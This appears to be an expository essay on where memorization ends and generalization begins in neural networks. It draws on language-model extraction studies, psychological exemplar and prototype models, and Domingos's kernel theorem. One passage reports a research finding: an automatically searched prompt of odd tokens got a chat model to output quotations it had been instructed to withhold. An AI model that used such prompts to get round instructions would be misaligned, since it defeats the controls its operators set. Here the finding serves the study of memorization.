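# Where Memorization Ends and Learned Generalization Begins in Neural Networks

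## What the words mean and why the line is disputed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. Memorization is the retention of particular training examples. A network generalizes when it uses regularities it has learned to perform correctly on inputs that were not among those examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do both, and researchers have no agreed way of saying where one stops and the other starts. *SoK*, a survey of the subject by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), does not settle where the boundary lies and roughly describes memorization as "learning that involves only little generalization".

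Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short scene in the style of Ernest Hemingway, in which two young people from feuding families fall in love, and one of them quotes Shakespeare and mentions the year Shakespeare died. A good reply contains the line "But soft, what light through yonder window breaks?", the number 1616, the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, and short, flat sentences with few adjectives. The line has to match its source letter for letter. The date is a fact that thousands of documents state in different words. The plot stays the same even if every name changes, and the style can appear in sentences Hemingway never wrote. Which of the four did the model memorize? Hartmann and colleagues list verbatim text, facts, ideas and writing styles among the things a model can memorize, but they hold that repeating a fact from the training data takes no generalization, imitating a style takes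 some, and writing a new story takes a lot.

If a model solves a test problem because the problem was in its training data, its score is weak evidence of how it will do on new problems. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore want evaluators to separate reasoning from recall. Whether a model has memorized a work also bears on copyright liability, although copyright has its own notion of a copy. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes positions ranging from the view that training on a work is already a violation to the view that only word-for-word output is.

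### What training does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers that start out random, and large models have billions of them. During pretraining, engineers run documents from the web, books and other sources through the model. At each position, the training algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that really follows and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

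A model can lower its loss on a training sentence by learning grammar or by storing a copy of the sentence. To measure how much of what it learned carries over to new text, researchers test it on held-out data, which comes from the same source but isn't used in training. Models can perform much better on their training data than on held-out data. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained small models on news articles for 60 passes through the data. By the end, the models correctly predicted 47.6 percent of tokens in the articles they had trained on and 31.1 percent in held-out ones. Performance on held-out text had begun to fall after about five passes.

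A probability also gives a code length, the number of bits a compression program would need to write a token using the model's predictions. The code length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes 3. The average code length per token is the loss, up to a choice of units. In an invented example, a trained model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the sentence takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. Before training, all 65,536 possible tokens were equally likely, so each token took 16 bits and the sentence took 48. A second model, trained on plenty of other English but not on this sentence, needs 9 bits. English in general therefore accounts for 39 bits of the first model's 42-bit reduction, and the other 3 seem to come from training on the sentence itself.

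### Three definitions of memorization

The simplest definition of memorization is verbatim reproduction. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) counts a training sequence as memorized if the model, given the first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produces the following 32 exactly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) instead uses 25 tokens of prompt and 25 of continuation. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) counts any output of at least 50 tokens that occurs in the training data. It describes this threshold as "somewhat arbitrary", though the ranking of models stayed much the same at 40 and 100 tokens.

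Exact matching can miss memorized text. When Eichin and colleagues rechecked sequences from a published list of memorized text, 10 to 20 percent failed the test, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes sequences that occur thousands of times in the training data and still fail, many because the model's version differs in characters that do not affect the meaning. A developer can also hide a text without removing it from the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations, and the instruction worked, but a short prompt of odd tokens, which they found by automated search, still produced the quotation.

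A second definition looks at dependence on a single example. A document is memorized, in this sense, to the extent that the model predicts it well only if it trained on it:

*memorization of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x*

This is called counterfactual memorization. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models but not the other 300. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that weren't. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Machine-written notices about stock options, nearly identical from one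 company to the next, scored below 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39).

That last result is intended, because the definition is meant to filter out common knowledge and keep only rare details. Awkwardly, this means the line from *Romeo and Juliet* counts as barely memorized, even though it is the best-known sentence in the scene. Thousands of documents contain it, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

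The third definition uses code length. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) divide a model's information about its training data into generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorization, which is any further information about the particular dataset. For example, a training text might give the 31-digit value of 2<sup>100</sup>. A model that can multiply doesn't need to store the digits, so they should not count as memorized. To measure unintended memorization, they take a reference model that stands in for the general pattern, as in the 6-bit and 9-bit comparison above, and count how many bits shorter the code for the data becomes when the model under study is also available. Their estimate that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter rests on this measure. The result depends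 on the reference model. The true pattern is known exactly for random strings, but for ordinary text they used a larger model trained on far more data, which only approximates "English in general".

### Counting from one to a hundred

A chatbot that counts from one to a hundred reproduces a sequence that certainly occurs in its training data, so it has memorized the sequence under the verbatim definition. It has not memorized the sequence under the removal definition, because a model trained without one of the many documents that contain it would count just as well. Under the third definition there is almost nothing to memorize, because each next number is almost certain for a model that has the rule for writing numerals, and so takes almost no bits to encode.

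| Definition | Counting to 100 | The line from *Romeo and Juliet* | A detail found in one news report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reproduction | memorized | memorized | memorized, if the model can complete it |
| Dependence on one example | not memorized | not memorized | memorized |
| Information beyond the general pattern | not memorized | depends on the reference model | memorized |

Schwarzschild and colleagues met the same problem when they defined a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it. The prompt "Count from 1 to 1000" is much shorter than its output, so the output would qualify as memorized. They put such cases in a "gray area" and set them aside because their concern was creative works. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, object that this definition risks treating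 ordinary learning as memorization. In their example, an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it from knowing the language, so less of that speaker's recital is rote.

Their measure, contextual memorization, builds on this by counting a string as memorized only once the model predicts it better than a model trained without it ever does. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an invented language and followed three of them, one common, one less common and one rare. Under a fixed loss threshold, which is close in spirit to the verbatim definition, memorization began after 6 passes through the data for the common string, 10 for the less common one and 12 for the rare one. Both removal-based measures reversed this order for the same training run. The common string shared more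 of its construction rules with other strings, so a model could predict it fairly well without having seen it, and a model that had seen it needed to predict it better for it to count as memorized.

The choice of definition also changes estimates of memorization in real text. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) point out that a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that is a common placeholder name. They compared the probability of a continuation after its own training prompt with its average probability after prompts drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorized were also likely after many other prompts. This is good evidence against treating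 every exact match as recall of one passage, but weaker evidence that nothing was stored, because a model also has to learn stock phrases such as "United States of America" from its training data.

### Two intuitions, and why the output cannot decide

Much of the dispute rests on two intuitions. The first is that whatever comes from the data is stored data. On this view, the parameters begin as random numbers, so everything the model later knows about its training texts must be stored in them. Hemingway's rhythm is then stored from his books just as the Shakespeare line is stored from Shakespeare's, only blended with more material. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) defends a related but more moderate idea, that memorization is the foundation from which generalization emerges, whereas classical learning theory treated the two as opposites. The first intuition is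 right about where the information came from, but as a definition of memorization it covers everything a model learns, including grammar and arithmetic. Hartmann and colleagues call it naive because applying it would amount to working out everything a model has learned.

The second intuition is that whatever works on new inputs is learned. A program that correctly adds two numbers it has never been given together cannot be looking up the answer. This is persuasive for addition, but a text can be missing from the training data even though its content appears there in other documents. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports completions of texts that researchers had filtered out of the training data. Some of these texts follow a pattern, such as a run of December dates with their weekdays, the letters of the alphabet, or a list that goes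 "Part 1, Part 2" and so on. Another is a list of American presidents with their terms of office. No rule yields 1801–1809 for Thomas Jefferson, so the model must have got the dates from other documents.

A correct output alone therefore does little to show whether a model memorized or generalized. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training documents which state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at a certain university. A model that correctly names where A studies may have read the answer in training, inferred it from the two facts, or guessed. Similarly, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) argue in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that a model may reproduce training text because general regularities were enough to predict it.

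### Four tests

Researchers have four ways of investigating what produced a model's output. The first is to test whether the ability works on new inputs, using either held-out data or slightly altered versions of familiar problems. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered problems for models that write computer code. They hypothesized that performance on memorized material collapses after small changes, while performance based on real understanding degrades slowly. They concede that performance could also collapse because the model never knew enough to solve the altered problem.

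Researchers can apply the removal definition by testing whether a model's output depends on one training example. This test comes closest to a controlled experiment, but it takes a lot of computation. Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a model for each of the 50 text pairs they checked, and Zhang and colleagues used models with about 112 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots have.

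One way to measure memorization is to count the bits a model holds about an example beyond those the general rule would explain. This measure is most precise when someone wrote the rule and can calculate its code length, as with an invented grammar. Nobody has the rule for a novel or a news article, so a reference model has to stand in for it, and the result depends on what that model has learned.

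To learn what a network computes internally, researchers examine its parameters and intermediate calculations, then alter them to see what breaks. Eichin and colleagues traced memorized passages through the training of the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The lower layers, which process the text first, were the most involved, and the researchers could suppress the memorized passages in the finished model by altering a small set of influential parameters. Much of the memorization happened early, before or alongside the model's first gains in basic grammar. The study followed only 128 sequences per model, split equally among four groups, and it identified which parts of the network the passages depend on but not the calculation that produces them. Researchers have worked out a complete procedure only in much smaller networks.

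## Sorting invented categories: stored examples or an averaged prototype

Psychologists were debating memorization and abstraction in people long before large language models existed. A child who has met twenty dogs can recognize the twenty-first. An exemplar model of categorization assumes that people compare a new item with stored individual examples, such as the particular dogs the child remembers. A prototype model assumes that they compare it with one averaged summary of each category, something like an average dog. Experimenters could not inspect a participant's memory directly, so they invented categories that nobody could have met before and controlled every example that participants saw.

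### The evidence for averages

In 1968 the psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots. They made the patterns by shifting the dots of a few originals, or prototypes, which participants did not see during training. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) summarizes the results of this experiment and a decade of similar ones. People sorted the unseen prototypes almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had practised on, and did worse on other new patterns. When several days passed before the test, their performance dropped more on the practised patterns than on the prototypes.

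Both results look like evidence that people store an average. If they remembered only the practised patterns, it would seem odd for them to do so well on one they had never seen, and odder still for their accuracy on it to hold up better over time than their accuracy on the practised ones. Posner and Keele proposed that people form an impression of a category's central tendency and also remember some particular items.

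In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most everyday categories have no exact definition and that people regard some members as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin, which can't fly. This work helped inspire prototype models, but it is weaker evidence for them than it may seem. Rosch wrote that her principles concerned how categories form in a culture, and that she did not intend them as a model of how adults mentally process categories.

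### Two models and nine cards

Medin and Schaffer thought that stored examples might explain the results without any average, and looked for a case where the two kinds of model make opposite predictions. They used cards showing geometric shapes that varied in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two possible values, so four digits describe a card. For example, 1010 might stand for one large red circle. Participants learned to sort nine cards into two categories:

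- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Psychologists call this the 5-4 structure. No single feature decides the category, although a 1 in any position is more common in A than in B. The main comparison is between the A cards 1110 and 1010, which differ only in the second digit.

Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, the context model, gives the probability of answering "A" as

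*P(A) = total similarity to the stored A cards ÷ total similarity to all stored cards*

Two identical cards have a similarity of 1. Each feature on which two cards differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose this number is 0.25 for every feature. The card 1110 has a total similarity of 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 1.44 to the A cards, counting itself, and of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.004 + 0.016 = 0.52 to the B cards. The probability of "A" is 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.52), or 0.73. For the card 1010, the totals are 1.53 and 0.20, so the probability of "A" is 0.88.

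The card 1010 does better because two other A cards differ from it in only one feature, and no B card does. The card 1110 has only one such neighbour in A and two in B. Multiplication makes close neighbours count far more than distant ones and lets a single difference outweigh many shared features. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but nobody mistakes for one, because it isn't alive.

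A prototype model first averages the cards in each category. The average A card is (0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6) and the average B card is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The probability then depends only on these two points:

*P(A) = similarity to the A average ÷ (similarity to the A average + similarity to the B average)*

To keep the comparison fair, similarity is again multiplied by 0.25 for each full unit of difference. The card 1110 lies 1.4 units from the A average and 1010 lies 1.6 units from it, while both lie 2.25 units from the B average. The probability of sorting the card into A is therefore 0.76 for 1110 and 0.71 for 1010, so this model predicts that 1110 is easier. Changing how much attention people pay to each feature cannot reverse the order, since the cards differ only on the second feature and a 1 there is more typical of A.

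| Card | Shown in training? | P(A), stored examples | P(A), averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | yes | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1010 | yes | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 1111 | no | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to features that vary by degree, such as brightness. In his generalized context model, the similarity of items *x* and *y* is

*similarity = exp(−c × Σ w<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>k</sub>|)*

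where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of attention a person gives to feature *k*, and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This is the version of the formula for which distances along separate features simply add up. With two-valued features it reduces to the multiplication above, since a difference on feature *k* multiplies similarity by exp(−*c w<sub>k</sub>*).

### What people did with the cards

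Thirty-two volunteers went through the nine cards up to 16 times, and the experimenter told them after each answer whether it was right. They made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110, as the context model predicts, with averages of 3.3 and 4.9. On a test afterwards, they sorted 1010 correctly 88 percent of the time and 1110 correctly 78 percent of the time. When Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawn faces, participants again made fewer errors on 1010, averaging 4.2 compared with 5.5 on 1110, but this difference was reliable only among the 14 of 32 who mastered the task. On the final test, people sorted both of these faces correctly 97 percent of the time.

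The evidence against averages comes mainly from errors during learning. On the final tests, the context model ranked the items by difficulty only slightly better than a general model that adds up evidence from separate features and includes prototype models as special cases. The context model's correlations with people's results were 0.81 for the cards and 0.92 for the faces, compared with 0.79 and 0.89 for the general model.

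People also saw the card 1111 for the first time on the final test. It has the most common A value for every feature, and they put it in category A 94 percent of the time. They wrongly called most of the new cards old, but 1111 was the only one that all 32 participants got wrong. Both models in the table give it a high score, so sorting an unseen prototype easily does not show that people have stored one.

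J. David Smith and John Paul Minda disputed the larger conclusion in *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), a reanalysis of 30 sets of results that used the 5-4 structure. They argued that the structure encourages people to memorize because it has few items, is hard to learn and has poorly separated categories. The worked example shows this poor separation, since the two averages are so close that the prototype model puts the training card 1100 into B with a probability of only 0.59. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, cite an experiment in which only 36 of 96 people got through all nine items without an error in 32 attempts. People might well learn everyday categories, such as dogs and chairs, differently.

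Smith and Minda's other main objection is that a model that compares items with stored examples automatically does better on the items it was trained on, because each one matches itself perfectly. People also do better on those items, which helps the model fit the results. When Smith and Minda gave other models the same advantage, those models fitted the results equally well. They also reported that an important pattern predicted by exemplar theory did not appear across the 30 sets overall. The context model is still a workable explanation of the card results, but it is not established as a general theory of how people form categories.

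### Why stored examples can look like an average

A system that stores only examples can generalize because it classifies a new item by its similarity to those examples. An unseen prototype is especially easy to classify because experimenters usually build the training items around it. The card 1111 differs in only one feature from four of the five A cards and in at least two features from every B card, so it closely resembles most of category A. The system doesn't store an average of the A cards; it computes one only implicitly, when it compares the new card with the stored ones.

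The same model can explain why people's accuracy falls faster on practised items than on unseen ones. Medin and Schaffer assume that memories grow less distinct with time, so different items seem more alike. If the similarity factor in the 5-4 example rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as a result, the probability of answering "A" to the practised card 1010 falls from 0.97 to 0.72. For the unseen card 1111, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.77. The drop is larger for 1010 because people's answers relied heavily on a sharp memory of that card, and they had no memory of 1111. Summed similarity may also account for false recognition. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* develops the idea that people judge an item familiar when its total similarity to everything in memory is high, whether or not they have seen it before.

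Stored examples also preserve information that an average loses. Zubek and Kuncheva give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a typical basketball and a typical watermelon. Comparing the sphere with the two averages would not favor either category, but it is more likely to be a watermelon because watermelons vary more in size.

Both models predict success on new items, so that success can't distinguish them. Removing one example doesn't separate them cleanly either when categories are this small. Removing card 1010 from the training set lowers the exemplar model's probability of answering "A" to that card from 0.88 to 0.72. It also lowers the prototype model's probability, from 0.71 to 0.59, because removing one of five cards moves the average. With thousands of examples, removing one would hardly move the average, but a stored example can still matter a great deal to an unusual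 item with few neighbours.

### From one average to every example

Prototype and exemplar theories differ less in their mathematics than the long debate among researchers suggests. Zubek and Kuncheva point out that both represent a category as a set of points and compare new items with those points. A prototype model uses one point per category, and an exemplar model uses one per training item. A model can also use any number in between, for instance by averaging small dogs into one point and large dogs into another.

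Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, fitted the whole range of models to each of the 30 sets of results that Smith and Minda had collected, then ranked the models. There are 52 ways to divide five A items into groups and 15 ways to divide four B items, so averaging within the groups gives 52 × 15 = 780 models, including the pure prototype model and the pure exemplar model.

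The exemplar model had the best average rank, but it ranked first in only two sets, and the prototype model ranked first in none. In the other 28 sets an intermediate model ranked first, though not always the same one. When people had to answer against a deadline, the pure prototype model did very well, and the best model used two averages for category A and one for category B. For results from early in learning, the best model merged two category A items and kept every other example separate. These findings favour stored examples for this task, but they give little reason to think that people always work at the same level of detail.

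The range between prototypes and stored examples also has a statistical description. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) treat learning a category as estimating how probable each possible item is within it. A prototype model assumes a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, and learns its centre. An exemplar model builds the shape from the examples, placing a small bump of probability around each one. Mixtures of several bumps, each covering many examples, fall between these extremes. In an exemplar model, the function that defines each bump is a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has argued that trained neural networks can also be written as weighted sums over their training examples.

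### Stored examples in language

Researchers have had the same argument about how children learn language. A child who knows "dogs" and "bugs" can form the plural of a made-up word such as "wug". Linguists often explain this with an abstract rule that adds an ending to any noun. In 2020 the psychologist Ben Ambridge argued that such abilities come from stored examples rather than stored abstractions. On his account, the child needs no rule for plurals because "wug" resembles words whose plurals the child has already heard.

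Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank replied with a commentary, "What counts as an exemplar model, anyway?". According to Misra and Kim's *Abstraction via exemplars* (2023), they argue that neural language models fit neither side of the debate. The models' parameters hold a compressed summary of the training examples, shaped by the task of predicting words, rather than a list of the examples. Nobody programs grammatical categories into the models, yet they often behave as though they had such categories.

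This is a serious problem for a strict exemplar theory. If compressed traces count as stored examples, every trained network is an exemplar model and the term rules nothing out. The theory makes a substantive claim if only separately retrievable examples count, but then the ability of networks to generalize no longer supports it. Ambridge changed his mind in the same issue of the journal, in a response to commentators titled "Abstractions made of exemplars or 'You're all right, and I've changed my mind'". The first half of that title describes a view in which learners make abstractions out of examples, so the two are no longer competing explanations.

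Misra and Kim looked for such an abstraction in BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. They built on an earlier experiment by Kim and Paul Smolensky, who trained BERT on two invented words in sentences such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!". The training adjusted only the new words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. BERT then had to choose between the new words in sentences that shared no vocabulary with the training sentences. It tended to put "wug" where a noun belongs and "dax" where an adjective belongs.

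Misra and Kim found that, during training, the embedding of a new noun moved towards those of familiar nouns, and the embedding of a new adjective towards those of familiar adjectives. To test whether this position alone could produce the behaviour, they skipped the training. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, picked random points in the region of familiar words from one category, and converted these points back into embeddings for new words. BERT chose correctly 80 percent of the time for nouns against adjectives, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 70 percent for adjectives against verbs to 93 percent for adjectives against adverbs.

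The result is good evidence that being near known nouns makes BERT treat a new word as a noun. It is weaker evidence that the known nouns act as exemplars in the psychologists' sense. Each embedding condenses a word's use across many sentences, and two coordinates leave out most of what distinguishes one noun from another. A model that stored only the rough location of nouns would pass the same test.

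### Exemplars and averages inside networks

Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, built the psychological theories into networks that recognize images. An ordinary image network converts a picture into a list of numbers, which its final layer uses to choose a category. They replaced that layer with one that measures distances to learned points. Each category had one point in the prototype version and 5,000 in the exemplar version, the same number as the category's training images. A mixture version used a number in between.

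They trained the networks on photographs with a single label each, such as "dog" or "ship". They compared the networks' probabilities with more than 500,000 judgments by people, about 50 for each of 10,000 other photographs. If 60 percent of people saw a dog in a blurry picture and 40 percent saw a cat, a network scored well by giving similar probabilities. In the better of two network designs, the average error was 0.78 for the ordinary network, 0.57 for the exemplar version, 0.55 for the simplest prototype version and 0.45 for the mixture. Accuracy on the correct labels stayed at about 92 percent.

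The exemplar version had no clear advantage over a single prototype, and the intermediate version matched people most closely. But Singh and colleagues reported only the best of the mixtures they tried, which favors the intermediate version. The exemplar version also did more than store images. Its points started at the positions the untrained network gave to the training images, but training then moved them, so they may no longer have represented particular photographs.

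Language models face a similar choice between the particular and the general whenever a context is rare. After a phrase that occurred twice in its training data, a model can predict the next word from those two occurrences or from what usually follows similar phrases. Statisticians have a standard compromise, adaptive partial pooling, which mixes the two sources according to how much evidence there is for each:

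*estimate = λ × (average in this context) + (1 − λ) × (average across similar contexts), where λ = n ÷ (n + k)*

Here *n* is the number of times the context has occurred, and *k* is the variation within a context divided by the variation between contexts, so *k* is small when contexts differ a lot. In an invented example, *k* is 4 and the word "A" follows a group of phrases 30 percent of the time. If one phrase has occurred once, followed by "A", then λ is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If the phrase has occurred 36 times, always followed by "A", λ is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.93. The learner relies mostly on the group until it has enough evidence about the individual phrase.

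Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, behaves this way. The training data came from an invented language in which every string has three tokens: one that GPT-2 had never encountered, then X or Y, then A or B. The chance of ending in A depended on both the middle token and the particular first token. Some first tokens were common and many were rare. Kapatsinski wrote the rules and so knew the true probabilities.

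After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned the effect of X and Y but treated all contexts ending in the same middle token alike. By the twentieth pass, it distinguished individual first tokens. In terms of the older debate, it began with something like one summary per group and moved towards separate records. In between, it relied more on the group when a context was rare, as the formula requires. It also pooled less when the contexts in a group behaved differently from one another, and more when the group contained many distinct contexts. A conventional statistical model with partial pooling showed the same pattern.

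GPT-2 came closest to the true probabilities on the eleventh pass, around when context frequency affected pooling most. Further training made the match worse, because GPT-2's predictions increasingly followed the few chance outcomes in its training data for rare contexts. By the fortieth pass, frequency no longer had a statistically significant effect on pooling, though the group still influenced predictions somewhat at the fiftieth. The statistical model generally came closer to the true probabilities than GPT-2 did.

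Kapatsinski compared only behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-2 calculates anything like the formula. The language was also small enough for GPT-2 to memorize completely, and its endings were partly random by design. In real text, a long context may determine the next word almost entirely, and a model that bases its prediction on a single occurrence will then often be right. Kapatsinski suspects that large language models come to rely on rare contexts more than people do, but the experiment did not test models of that size.

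## Domingos's theorem: a trained network as a weighted sum of its examples

Psychologists who build exemplar models decide in advance that the model will store its examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that ordinary training has much the same result in a neural network, whatever the network's design. A kernel machine compares a new input with its training examples and adds up the results:

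*prediction for x = b + a<sub>1</sub>K(x, x<sub>1</sub>) + a<sub>2</sub>K(x, x<sub>2</sub>) + …*

Here *K* is the kernel (a similarity measure), each *a* sets how much one example counts, and *b* is a constant. Domingos describes this as a method that "simply memorizes the data", and concludes that a network's weights are in effect its training examples laid on top of one another. The proof is short and holds under its assumptions, but it is much less clear whether it shows that a trained network is a memorizer.

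### How the theorem works

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, the algorithm calculates ∂L/∂w<sub>j</sub>, the rate at which the loss *L* rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight the other way:

*change in w<sub>j</sub> = −ε × ∂L/∂w<sub>j</sub>*

The step size ε is a small number. When the weights move, the network's output *f(x)* also changes for inputs outside the training data. For a small step, this change is close to the sum of the effects of the individual weights:

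*change in f(x) ≈ Σ<sub>j</sub> ∂f(x)/∂w<sub>j</sub> × (change in w<sub>j</sub>)*

The loss is a sum over the training examples, and a weight affects the loss on example *i* only through the output *f(x<sub>i</sub>)*. Therefore

*∂L/∂w<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sub>i</sub> × ∂f(x<sub>i</sub>)/∂w<sub>j</sub>*

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which the loss on example *i* rises with the output. If the loss is half the squared error, *e<sub>i</sub>* is simply the error, the output minus the correct answer. Combining the three formulas gives

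*change in f(x) ≈ −ε × Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sub>i</sub> K<sub>t</sub>(x, x<sub>i</sub>), where K<sub>t</sub>(x, x<sub>i</sub>) = Σ<sub>j</sub> ∂f(x)/∂w<sub>j</sub> × ∂f(x<sub>i</sub>)/∂w<sub>j</sub>*

*K<sub>t</sub>* is the tangent kernel at step *t*. It is large when the same change to the weights would push the outputs for both inputs in the same direction. The inputs don't have to look alike. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be any distance apart and still be similar by this measure.

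The last stage adds up all the steps. The path kernel is the tangent kernel summed over the whole of training, with each step multiplied by its size. As the steps become infinitely small, the sum turns into an integral and the approximations become exact:

*f(x) = f<sub>0</sub>(x) + Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>i</sub> K<sub>path</sub>(x, x<sub>i</sub>)*

Here *f<sub>0</sub>(x)* is the output before training. The coefficient *a<sub>i</sub>* is minus the average of *e<sub>i</sub>* over training, weighted at each moment by the tangent kernel between *x* and *x<sub>i</sub>*.

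### One weight and two examples

The model *f(x) = wx*, whose single weight *w* starts at 0, illustrates the formula. The two training examples have inputs 1 and 2, and the correct output for both is 2. The loss is half the squared error, and training consists of one step of size 0.1.

Before the step, the model outputs 0 for both inputs, so both errors are −2. Raising *w* by a small amount raises the output by *x* times that amount, so the slope of the loss is (−2 × 1) + (−2 × 2) = −6. The weight moves to 0.6, and the model outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for the input 3.

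The kernel formula gives the same number. The tangent kernel of two inputs here is their product, so it is 3 for inputs 3 and 1, and 6 for inputs 3 and 2. The first example contributes 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 and the second contributes 0.1 × 2 × 6 = 1.2, for a total of 1.8. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that the formula is exact for a linear model like this one, even with large steps.

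The trained model is therefore both a learned slope and a sum over two examples. Someone who has only the slope, 0.6, can use the model but cannot work out which examples it was trained on, because a single example with input 1 and correct output 6 would have produced the same slope.

More steps of the same size bring the weight close to 1.2, the best compromise between the two examples, and the output for 3 close to 3.6. The contributions of the examples behave very differently:

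| Steps | Weight | From the first example | From the second example | Output for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.68 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.12 | 0.48 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 24.72 | −21.12 | 3.60 |

No line through zero fits both examples. Both pull the weight up at first, but once it passes 1, the model's output for the second example is too high, so that example pulls the weight down while the first keeps pulling it up. Between the tenth step and the hundredth, the model hardly changes, but the contributions grow much larger and cancel out. If a model can fit every example exactly, the errors shrink to zero and the contributions can settle. In general, though, an example's term in the sum records how hard it pulled during training, which is a poor measure of how much of it the finished model retains.

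### Is a kernel machine a memorizer?

Besides deriving the formula, Domingos notes that networks often seem to replay whole training examples, and that their performance can fall quickly as an input moves away from the nearest one, as statisticians would expect of a kernel method. He also doubts that networks discover new ways of representing data, arguing that the architecture fixes the available features in advance and gradient descent only selects among them.

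*Gradient Kernel Regression* (Calder, 2021) gives this last idea some support. Calder took a network with random weights, calculated its tangent kernel, and used the kernel to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s by their similarity to 100 training images. This method was right about 99 percent of the time. Training raised the network's own accuracy from 50 percent to the same 99 percent, but no higher. A random network has learned nothing about digits, so the useful similarities must have come from its architecture. But telling a 1 from a 7 is easy, and harder tasks may need features that only training can provide.

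The inference from "kernel machine" to "memorizer" has several gaps. An ordinary kernel machine's coefficients and constant stay fixed after training, but in the theorem both depend on the test input, as Domingos acknowledges. No single list of weighted examples would work for every input, because the weights would have to be recalculated each time from a record of the whole training run. According to Courtois and colleagues, the network's rate of change at a given moment is exactly a kernel machine, while the finished network is the sum of a long series of these machines, each with its own kernel.

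Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, avoided this problem for networks that classify inputs. They followed the actual training steps instead of assuming infinitely small ones. Within each step, they held the gradients of the training examples fixed and averaged the gradient of the test input along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. If the network initially gives the same output for every input, the trained network exactly equals a sum of kernel machines, one per step. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients if the rate *e<sub>i</sub>* for each example stays constant. They argue that the standard classification loss meets this condition when the calculation of log probabilities counts as part of the network.

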